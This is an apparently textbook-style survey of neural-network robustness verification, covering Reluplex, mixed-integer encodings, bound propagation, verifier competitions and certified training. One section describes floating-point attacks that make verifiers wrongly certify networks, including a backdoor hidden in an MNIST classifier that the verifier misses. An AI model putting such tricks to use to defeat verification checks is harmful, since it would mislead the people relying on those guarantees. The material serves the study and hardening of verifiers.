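A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method, the classic procedure for solving linear programs, to search for an input in the region that gives a forbidden output. If no such input exists, the region is safe.

Reluplex keeps separate variables for the value entering a neuron and the value leaving it, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function that should relate them. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two neurons, which receive x and −x, and an output that adds the two results. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. All variables start at zero. The algorithm raises the output to 0.5, and then the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5 so that the sum is right.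 That neuron now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which violates the ReLU, so the algorithm raises the incoming value to 0.5. This forces x to 0.5 and the second neuron's incoming value to −0.5, for which the outgoing value of 0 is already correct. All the constraints now hold, so the algorithm has found a solution, x = 0.5, without considering separate cases for each neuron being on or off.

Sometimes the repairs repeat in a cycle, so after five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case and solves each separately. It also keeps updating the range of values that each variable can take. Once the range of a neuron's input is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron's state is settled without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was enough to settle the rest.

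They tested Reluplex on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, rather than on image classifiers. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs and advises the aircraft whether to turn. Around one input, Reluplex found a counterexample at ℓ∞ distance 0.05 in 24 seconds and proved distance 0.025 safe in 609 seconds, so the robust radius lies between 0.025 and 0.05. Around another input, it took 6 seconds to prove distance 0.01 safe and about four hours to prove distance 0.1 safe. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each in under 100 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three, and no general-purpose logic solver solved more than two.

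Katz and colleagues criticized the grid method because its "safe" results depend on the grid representing the continuous region correctly. Huang and colleagues replied that Reluplex had handled 300 ReLUs, whereas their MNIST network had 630,016, and that the benefit of treating the region as continuous was not yet clear. The size comparison was a fair description of the state of the art in 2017, but the two-input example in their own paper is evidence against the second point. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on Reluplex to verify convolutional networks, a common design for images.

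### On and off as a variable

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much further with Gurobi by giving it a better description of the problem. In a mixed-integer program, all constraints are linear, but some variables may take only whole values. Suppose that the value x entering a neuron lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The neuron's output y then satisfies

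y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ x − l(1 − a),  with a either 0 or 1.

The variable a records whether the neuron is on. In the two-neuron network above, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2. If a = 1, the constraints y ≥ x and y ≤ x force y = x. If a = 0, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 force y = 0, and the last constraint becomes y ≤ x + 2, which always holds. So the constraints allow exactly the ReLU's input-output pairs.

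The optimizer first lets every variable a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, whose solution is a lower limit on the true margin. If the limit is positive, the region is safe. If not, the optimizer sets one of these variables to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the calculation for each value.

A neuron needs no such variable if l is at least zero or u is at most zero, because it then has the same state throughout the region. Tjeng and colleagues therefore focus mostly on finding good bounds. They try a quick calculation for each neuron first, and use a slower, more accurate one only if the first doesn't determine the neuron's state. Computing the bounds for the region around the image, rather than for all possible images, cut the average time on one MNIST network from 58 seconds to 3.5.

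The table shows results for MNIST under an ℓ∞ limit. The first four rows are separate networks of the same design, each trained for provable robustness at the ε shown. Shares are percentages of the test images. The optimizer ran for up to 20 minutes per image.

| Network | ε | Wrong before any change | Adversarial example found | Proved safe | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
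| Small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89 | 2.49 | 95.62 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23 | 6.45 | 89.32 | 0 | 7.3 |
| Small convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40 | 14.39 | 74.21 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Small convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13 | 22.85 | 51.02 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.54 | 97.26 | 0.01 | 46.3 |
| Small convolutional, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.25 | 92.79 | 3.00 | 135.7 |
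| Fully connected, trained against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02 | 5.72 | 90.26 | 0 | 3.7 |

When every test image is decided, the share proved safe is the exact robust accuracy rather than a lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to compute it for an MNIST classifier under an ℓ∞ limit. The exact figure also shows how many vulnerable images an attack misses. On the small network in the first row, PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for 0.27% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and for almost 10% at ε = 0.4.

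A network's size is a poor predictor of running time. Both small convolutional networks at ε = 0.1 have 4,804 ReLUs, but the one trained against PGD took almost 40 times as long as the one trained for provable robustness. The bounds left an average of 546 ReLUs open in the first network and 121 in the second. The method could handle a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, leaving only 0.31% of images undecided at ε = 8/255, because that network had also been trained for provable robustness. It was a poor classifier, however, labelling 27% of unchanged images correctly, and the optimizer proved 22% safe.

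### Fewer cases than images?

Listing the on/off cases would by itself be no easier than listing the images, because in theory there are more cases than images. The small network's 4,804 neurons have 2⁴⁸⁰⁴ combinations of states, or about 10¹⁴⁴⁶. Around an MNIST image at ε = 0.1, each pixel can take at most 51 of the 256 stored values, so the region holds at most 51⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹³³⁹.

A verifier can discard many cases at once. Bounds fix the states of all but about 121 neurons before the search begins, and a single linear program can then rule out every case in which a few of the remaining neurons have particular states. For the first network in the table, the optimizer explored fewer than two branches per image on average, and none for at least half of the images. A program that runs the network on one image at a time cannot rule out many images at once, because it cannot infer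 anything about the next image from one label.

The continuous region also contains points that no image file can store. If the region is safe, so is every stored image within it. But an adversarial example found by the verifier may stop being adversarial when its pixels are rounded to whole brightness levels, so the result can be "unsafe" even when every stored image in the region is safe.

### How hard the problem is in general

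Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks, which means deciding whether some input in the region gives a forbidden output, is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Here the evidence is an input that gives a forbidden output, which a computer can check by running the network on it. The problem is "complete" because every other question in NP can be translated into it.

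The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU evaluates this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

The result is 0 when p and q are 0 and r is 1, and 1 for the other seven choices. A final neuron adds up the results for all n clauses. The network can output n only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that determines whether the network can output n therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

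This requires inputs of exactly 0 or 1 (or close to them), whereas a region also contains everything in between. To exclude the values in between, the printed proof requires ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but the sum is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is still allowed. The theorem is still true, and one neuron is enough to repair the proof. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be zero leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

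Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, the theorem rules out a complete verifier that is fast on every network and every region. It does not show that image classifiers are among the hard cases, and the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues settled in seconds are not. It also allows fast verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown", such as those based on bound propagation. A complete verifier with a time limit likewise leaves the hardest cases open.

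One adversarial image is enough to show that a region is unsafe, but proving that a region is safe may require covering an enormous number of cases. For one property of the aircraft networks, Reluplex made 1.5 million splits over more than four days and still timed out on four of the 45 networks. Counting the adversarial examples is even harder in theory, since it belongs to the class #P.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

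All these methods prove statements about networks that compute with exact real numbers, but both the verifiers and deployed networks round. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

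Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to attack MIPVerify, the verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues. The attacker can choose only the input. They started with an image that the verifier had proved safe and gradually darkened it until it was within 10⁻⁷ in brightness of the point where the result would change to "unsafe". The lowest margin in the region was then barely above zero, and they could make the verifier supply an image with almost that margin. They then added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to this image's values. Changes this small have almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but they shift the rounding errors, and after enough attempts the computed margin fell below zero.

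The result was an adversarial example in a region that the verifier had declared safe. Jia and Rinard constructed such examples for five ways of computing a convolution in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Each way needs its own examples because each rounds differently. The darkened images were not in the test set, which limits the attack's practical importance. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

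Requiring a slightly larger margin before trusting a proof does not stop these attacks if the attacker also supplies the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network in which one neuron should compute ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The answer is 1 in that order, but 0 if a program adds 1 to ω first, because rounding loses the 1. The deployed network adds in the correct order, but nobody controls the order inside the verifier's optimizer. The error therefore hides an entire class of outputs from the verifier, however large a margin the user demands.

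Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings of this network with three optimizers. Every time, the region contained adversarial examples and MIPVerify reported it safe. A weight of 2⁵⁴ looks suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, typical weights are only about 2. MIPVerify wrongly reported these networks safe with all three optimizers in at least 92% of cases at the smallest ω, and in every case at larger ones.

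They also used the trick to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, and the verifier missed it. The backdoor is triggered when the top-left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05. Changing the weights very slightly defends against this attack by stopping the two large numbers from cancelling, but Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to survive this defence.

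Both attacks depend on a mismatch between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's, which can exist even when the verifier computes exactly with real numbers. In 2025, Szász and colleagues exploited this by building networks that misbehave only in a chosen computing environment. To rule out such behaviour, a verifier has to model the environment as well as the weights.

### Verifiers with ordinary bugs

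Verifiers are large programs and can contain mistakes other than rounding errors. These mistakes are hard to notice because if a verifier reports a difficult region as safe and nobody can find an adversarial example, the report looks like a success. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported that every region in one set was safe. The organizers later traced this to a problem with an external solver.

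*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers on regions in which the researchers have planted adversarial examples. They generate small random inputs and, for half of these, pick a point near the edge of the surrounding region. They then train a network to mislabel the picked points by a small margin, using adversarial training to remove other errors nearby. They keep a planted example only if AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both fail to find any adversarial example in its region. The finished test has 26 networks and 206 planted examples. In two networks they examined more closely, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs with the correct label.

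Each verifier had 100 seconds per region. The table lists every network for which a verifier wrongly reported "safe". The ranges come from two settings for how the program splits a problem.

| Network | Input values | ε | Hidden examples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 75 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling | 25 | 0.5 | 9 | 6–9 | 3–9 | 0 |
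| Tanh | 75 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 25 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 75 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first two programs used the same software package, which had a bug in how it handled average pooling. Average pooling replaces small windows of an image with their averages, and the package assumed that the windows never overlap or leave gaps. The package's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. A fourth verifier, PyRAT, and the 2024 version of Marabou did not report any unsafe region as safe.

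The verifiers gave false proofs only on networks with less common components, not on plain convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks. But most runs on the hidden examples ended without an answer, so the absence of false proofs is weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

### Making the proofs trustworthy

One remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value stays between them. Jia and Rinard note that some incomplete verifiers already do this and also allow for the rounding in the network itself. This works when the network computes its sums directly, but when they wrote, it was not known whether it stays effective for faster ways of computing convolutions, which rearrange the arithmetic. Mixed-integer optimizers with guaranteed rounding also existed, but they were slow and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

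Another remedy is to have the verifier write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Katz and colleagues proposed this in 2017, along with replaying the result in exact arithmetic. For the two-neuron network, a full proof that the margin never reaches zero has four lines:

- Both neurons on: a margin of zero or less needs x₁ ≥ 1.75, but x₁ ≤ 1.
- Only the first on: it needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3.5, but x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1.
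- Only the second on: it needs x₁ − x₂ ≥ 3.5, but x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ −1.
- Both off: it needs 3.5 ≤ 0.

Each line adds up a few inequalities and reaches a contradiction. A checker can check the arithmetic with exact fractions, however the verifier found the inequalities or rounded its numbers. A proof for a large network has the same form, with one line for every case the search had to close. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers each work only with a specific underlying verifier, so they can't be used to test most other programs.

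A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it still describes the ideal network rather than the one that runs on a computer. The two match if the network doesn't round unpredictably. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which compute with whole numbers. Whole-number sums are the same in any order as long as they stay within the range the computer can store. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites work showing that verifiers designed for ordinary networks can fail on quantized ones, so the verifier must work on the quantized network directly. Binarized networks are the most extreme form of quantization, and programs can now check proofs of how many adversarial inputs such a network has.

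## From 2018: faster proofs from bounds on the network's output

Exact verification is fast when bounds settle most neurons in advance, but slows down when hundreds remain open. From 2018, researchers developed methods that try to prove a region safe with bounds alone. These methods compute a simple set that is certain to contain all the scores the network can produce on the region, such as a range for each score, without working out those scores exactly. They then check the point in that set least favorable to the correct class. If the correct class still has the highest score there, it does so everywhere in the region, so the region contains no adversarial example.

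The simpler set also contains scores that no input in the region produces. If the worst point in the set has a negative margin, it may be one of those scores, so a failed proof doesn't show whether the region is safe. The methods are sound but incomplete. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that such failures usually become more common as the network gets deeper or ε gets larger.

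### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a layer that computes y = Wx + b from inputs between l and u:

lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

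W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ contains the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere in each. A weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights take their lowest values and inputs with negative weights take their highest. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network a few times.

Take the two-neuron margin from the exact proofs,

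3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, and the proof fails, although the exact minimum is 1.5.

The first neuron outputs 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). The calculation combines the two as if a single input could produce both, because an interval contains the largest possible value but not the inputs that produce it.

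These errors grow from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a tighter method with a version of it that used intervals for some of the neurons inside MNIST networks, at ε = 0.02. The final bounds differed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in a network with six such layers.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. The ReLU isn't linear, but two straight lines can enclose it. If the value z entering a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

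λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For the two neurons here, l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

margin ≥ 3.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 1.5 − x₁.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is lowest at x₁ = 1, where it equals 0.5, so the region is safe. This value is 1 below the exact minimum because the lines lie above the ReLUs. At (1, 0), for example, each neuron outputs 1 and each line gives 1.5.

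CROWN, a method from 2018, computes a lower bound on a deep network's margin by working backwards from the output. It starts with the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. It then replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it, from above where its coefficient is negative and from below where it is positive, so that the result never exceeds the true margin. It substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats these steps until the function depends only on the pixels. The minimum of this linear function is easy to find under an ℓ∞ limit, because each pixel moves the full distance in its worst direction, as in the one-step attack on a linear classifier.

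The slope λ of the lower line can be anything from 0 to 1, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − z/2, with z between −2 and 2. Its true minimum is 0. With λ = 0 the bound is −z/2, which falls to −1, and with λ = 1 it is z/2, which also falls to −1. With λ = ½ the bound is exactly 0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of every neuron by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Because every slope in the range is valid, getting stuck only leaves α-CROWN with a weaker bound than it could have found, whereas an attack that gets stuck can make an unsafe region look safe.

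### Branch and bound

When the bound is too weak, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and computes a new bound for each. Suppose the constant in the two-neuron margin is 2.8 instead of 3.5. The exact minimum is then 0.8, but the linear bound falls to −0.2. The table shows what happens as the verifier fixes neurons as on or off.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on the margin | Its lowest value | Next step |
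|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0.8 − x₁ | −0.2 | split |
| off | open | 1.8 − x₁/2 + x₂/2 | 0.8 | none, safe |
| on | open | 1.8 − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2 | −0.2 | split |
| on | on | 2.8 − 2x₁ | 0.8 | none, safe |
| on | off | 2.8 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | none, safe |

This method covers the whole square with three cases instead of the exact method's four, and the saving is much larger in a big network. It is complete for ReLU networks because no relaxation error remains once every neuron is fixed.

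A verifier can also split the inputs. If we cut the square at x₁ = 0 and compute new lines for each half, the bounds are 1.47 on the left and 0.13 on the right, so one cut is enough. Splitting inputs works well for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. An image has thousands of values, and halving the range of one barely changes the bounds, so verifiers usually split neurons instead.

Each case comes with a condition that the verifier can use to tighten the bound. Suppose the bound is 1 − x₁ − x₂ in a case where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Over the whole square it falls to −1. But the verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) for any β ≥ 0, since this term can only lower the bound where the condition holds. With β = 1 the expression is 1 everywhere, which is the exact minimum for that case. The method β-CROWN adjusts the β values by gradient steps along with the slopes, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program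 for each case. The remaining work is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that the software can compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

The program α,β-CROWN combines these methods. It runs α-CROWN first and uses branch and bound if the region is still undecided. It also adds inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states, and for some smaller networks it passes the problem to a mixed-integer optimizer. It won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2026.

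### Recent gains in speed and memory

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe Clip-and-Verify, an addition to α,β-CROWN, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It discards the parts of a region that the current bound already proves safe and tightens the limits on the neurons over the rest. In the example above, the bound 0.8 − x₁ is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.8, so only the strip from 0.8 to 1 remains. There, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −0.2 and 2, so the upper line fits more closely. The new bound is 0.62, which is positive, so the whole square is safe without any split. On networks that control moving systems, the developers report that clipping reduced the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

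Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by checking several images together. Their complete verifier, BaVerLy, picks images for which mostly the same neurons are on, bounds the region around each image separately up to a middle layer, and then encloses the results in one set. If the joint proof succeeds, all the regions are safe; otherwise, the solver identifies one suspect region, which BaVerLy checks alone before continuing with the others. Merging the regions at the pixels would not work, because even the two most similar MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞ distance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking images one at a time, and in the best case it took 6 hours instead of 24.

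Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two GPUs and assembled each layer only while it was in use. This gave exactly the same bounds and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights doesn't remove the main obstacle.

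### The verification competition

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. The organizers ran the other seven teams' programs on 16 regular and nine extended sets of tasks, called benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the three highest-ranked programs solved on six regular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
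|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100 | 99.1 | 90.6 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 100 | 97.3 | 92.7 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.6 |
| Small image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 43.0 |

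Programs have become faster on the aircraft tasks since Reluplex, which spent more than four days on one property and left four networks undecided. In 2025, three programs solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The CIFAR-100 figures are not certified accuracy, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that basic CROWN could already verify and kept some with known adversarial examples. The tasks are therefore harder than a random sample. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million weights. It was in the extended track, and some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel.

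Kaulen and colleagues scored the results twice, because some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. Under the strict rule, a counterexample had to break the property when the organizers reran it. Under the tolerant rule, it could miss by up to 10⁻⁶. Accepting more counterexamples puts more "safe" answers in the wrong:

| Program | Wrong answers, strict rule | Wrong answers, tolerant rule |
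|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

These counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs and reports "safe" if it finds no counterexample, which its developer acknowledges is unsound.

NNV's result on CIFAR-100 needs the same caution. Under the strict rule it had the highest score, with 190 proofs on 200 tasks. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on those tasks, so on at least 19 of them NNV received credit for a proof and α,β-CROWN for a counterexample. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

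The July 2026 edition was larger, with 13 ranked programs, 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, and 3,618 tasks. α,β-CROWN came first again. According to Ladner and colleagues, the runner-up was vibecheck, a new program that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, finished ninth.

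### Regions known to be safe

For most competition tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. So Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks and regions that they could prove safe by other means. These tests mainly measure how many safe regions a verifier fails to prove safe, whereas SoundnessBench uses hidden adversarial examples to expose false proofs.

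Troxell and colleagues designed one type of network to exploit the weakness of treating neurons separately. It combines many pairs of neurons like ReLU(1 + z) and ReLU(1 − z). The larger of the two is at least 1 for any z, but if z ranges from −2 to 2, intervals allow both to be zero at once. In another type, every layer shrinks differences between inputs, so a short calculation shows that the label can't change. The researchers also computed the exact robust radius of some ordinary ReLU networks with a mixed-integer program and set ε just below it.

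They ran five verifiers on 225 regions, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how many regions each one proved safe.

| Type of network | Regions | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired neurons, as above | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| ε just below the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Layers that shrink differences | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
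| Two attention designs | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial networks | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine types | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

Many of the zeros mean only that a program doesn't support that kind of network. The tests also ran on a CPU server, whereas α,β-CROWN was designed for GPUs. No program was best on every set of tasks. On an older set of MNIST tasks run on the same server, PyRAT solved 47 of 90 and α,β-CROWN solved 41.

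Several verifiers reported safe regions as unsafe, for example when ε was 0.999 times the exact radius. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances. The optimizer that computed the radius also rounds, so labels this close to the boundary are less certain than those that follow from a short calculation. A false "unsafe" is fairly harmless if the verifier supplies an image, since anyone can check the result by running the network on it.

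The more serious error appeared in a separate test with ε slightly above the exact radius, where adversarial examples do exist. One popular verifier declared such regions safe because it mishandled properties joined by "or". Robustness is such a property because a counterexample is an input that the network assigns to class 2 or class 3 or any other wrong class. The developers have fixed the bug.

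### Training networks that are easy to verify

Bounds are often too weak to prove that a region contains no adversarial examples, even for networks trained against attacks. Certified training changes the network so that weak bounds are enough. During training, the program computes intervals for the network's scores over the region around each image. For each wrong class, it subtracts the highest possible score of that class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss computed from these differences, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the region.

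Training on interval bounds lowers accuracy on unchanged images. In the two-neuron example, the interval bound on the margin is −0.5, so training would adjust the weights even though the true minimum is 1.5 and needs no correction. Shrinking the weights of both neurons by an eighth can raise the bound to zero. In a full network, training on these bounds favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, even where larger weights would separate the classes better and the errors that the intervals allow could never occur.

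Tighter bounds might seem to be the remedy, but networks trained with linear relaxations usually do worse than those trained with intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite work that blames the training process: tighter bounds change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss harder to minimize. The best recent methods mix two losses instead:

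(1 − w) · (loss on attacked images) + w · (loss from intervals).

The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately. Lowering w raises accuracy on both unchanged and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rises at first, then collapses when w gets too small. Melis and colleagues tested values of w between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, so a small share of interval loss is enough.

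Their own method, AD-CERT, changes the part of the loss that deals with attacks. It first trains a "teacher" network against attacks only, then trains a second network of the same design to give each attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged image. The table shows percentages of CIFAR-10 test images under an ℓ∞ limit, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier for AD-CERT.

| ε | Training | Unchanged images | AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
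|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attacks only (the teacher) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Intervals only | 67.49 | not given | 55.99 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Attacks only (the teacher) | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Intervals only | 48.51 | not given | 35.28 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84 | not given | 40.39 |

SortNet, which has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which bounds its sensitivity to changes in the input. Among ReLU networks, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy at both perturbation limits.

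"About 0" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds, though many of the teacher's images may well be safe. At 8/255, we know only that the teacher's robust accuracy is at most 41.99%, while AD-CERT's is between 35.84% and 36.69%. Certified training therefore nearly closes the gap between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs, but it lowers accuracy on unchanged images by about 20 points.

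The best classifier on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε, far above SortNet's 40.39%. Weak proofs explain little of this difference, since they account for less than one point for AD-CERT. The teacher has the same small seven-layer design as AD-CERT and also falls far short of 75%. Most of the difference probably comes from the RobustBench classifier's larger network and extra training images, which certified training has not yet exploited as fully.

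Certified accuracy has still improved a great deal. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues proved 22% of CIFAR-10 images safe at ε = 8/255 and 74% of MNIST images safe at ε = 0.3. AD-CERT reaches 93.98% on the MNIST test.

### How much depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training begins. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007 it proved 54.3% of the images safe on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for their ordinary accuracy.

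Le and Cao repeated the experiment with pictures of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to sort by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation of the share of images proved safe ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on ε. Le and Cao also split each set of 100 images in half to check whether the seeds that gave more proofs on one half also gave more on the other. On MNIST they nearly always did, but on the Mars pictures the correlation between the halves was as low as 0.31.

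They compare this spread with 11 papers that report improvements of at most 9.85 points in certified robustness, none with a confidence interval. The comparison casts less doubt on those results than it seems to, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, which leaves bounds loose, and chose values of ε at which the share of proofs drops from high to low, where small differences between networks matter most. Some of the spread may also reflect how hard each network is to verify rather than how robust it is, since a timeout counts as a failure. Certified training might reduce both effects, but Le and Cao did not test it.

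The warning still applies to small improvements. At 8/255, AD-CERT leads the next-best ReLU method by 0.32 points. But Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies for AD-CERT that differ by 0.24 points (35.84% and 35.60%) in two comparisons with the same training settings, so one run per method can't establish which is better. A certificate is valid for one network with fixed weights, whatever seed was used to train it. Retraining that network, even with the same data and settings, invalidates all its certificates, and the new network may have far fewer.

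## From 2018: certificates from limited sensitivity and from votes under noise

Bound propagation must be rerun for every image, because the bounds depend on the region around it. A Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a single constant covers a whole network. Once that constant is known, an image's class scores are enough to certify it.

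### A radius from the margin

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F for ℓ2 distance. A change δ to the image then moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. If the winning score falls by a and a rival score rises by b, then a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)², and a + b is largest when a and b are equal. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the label can't change as long as

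‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

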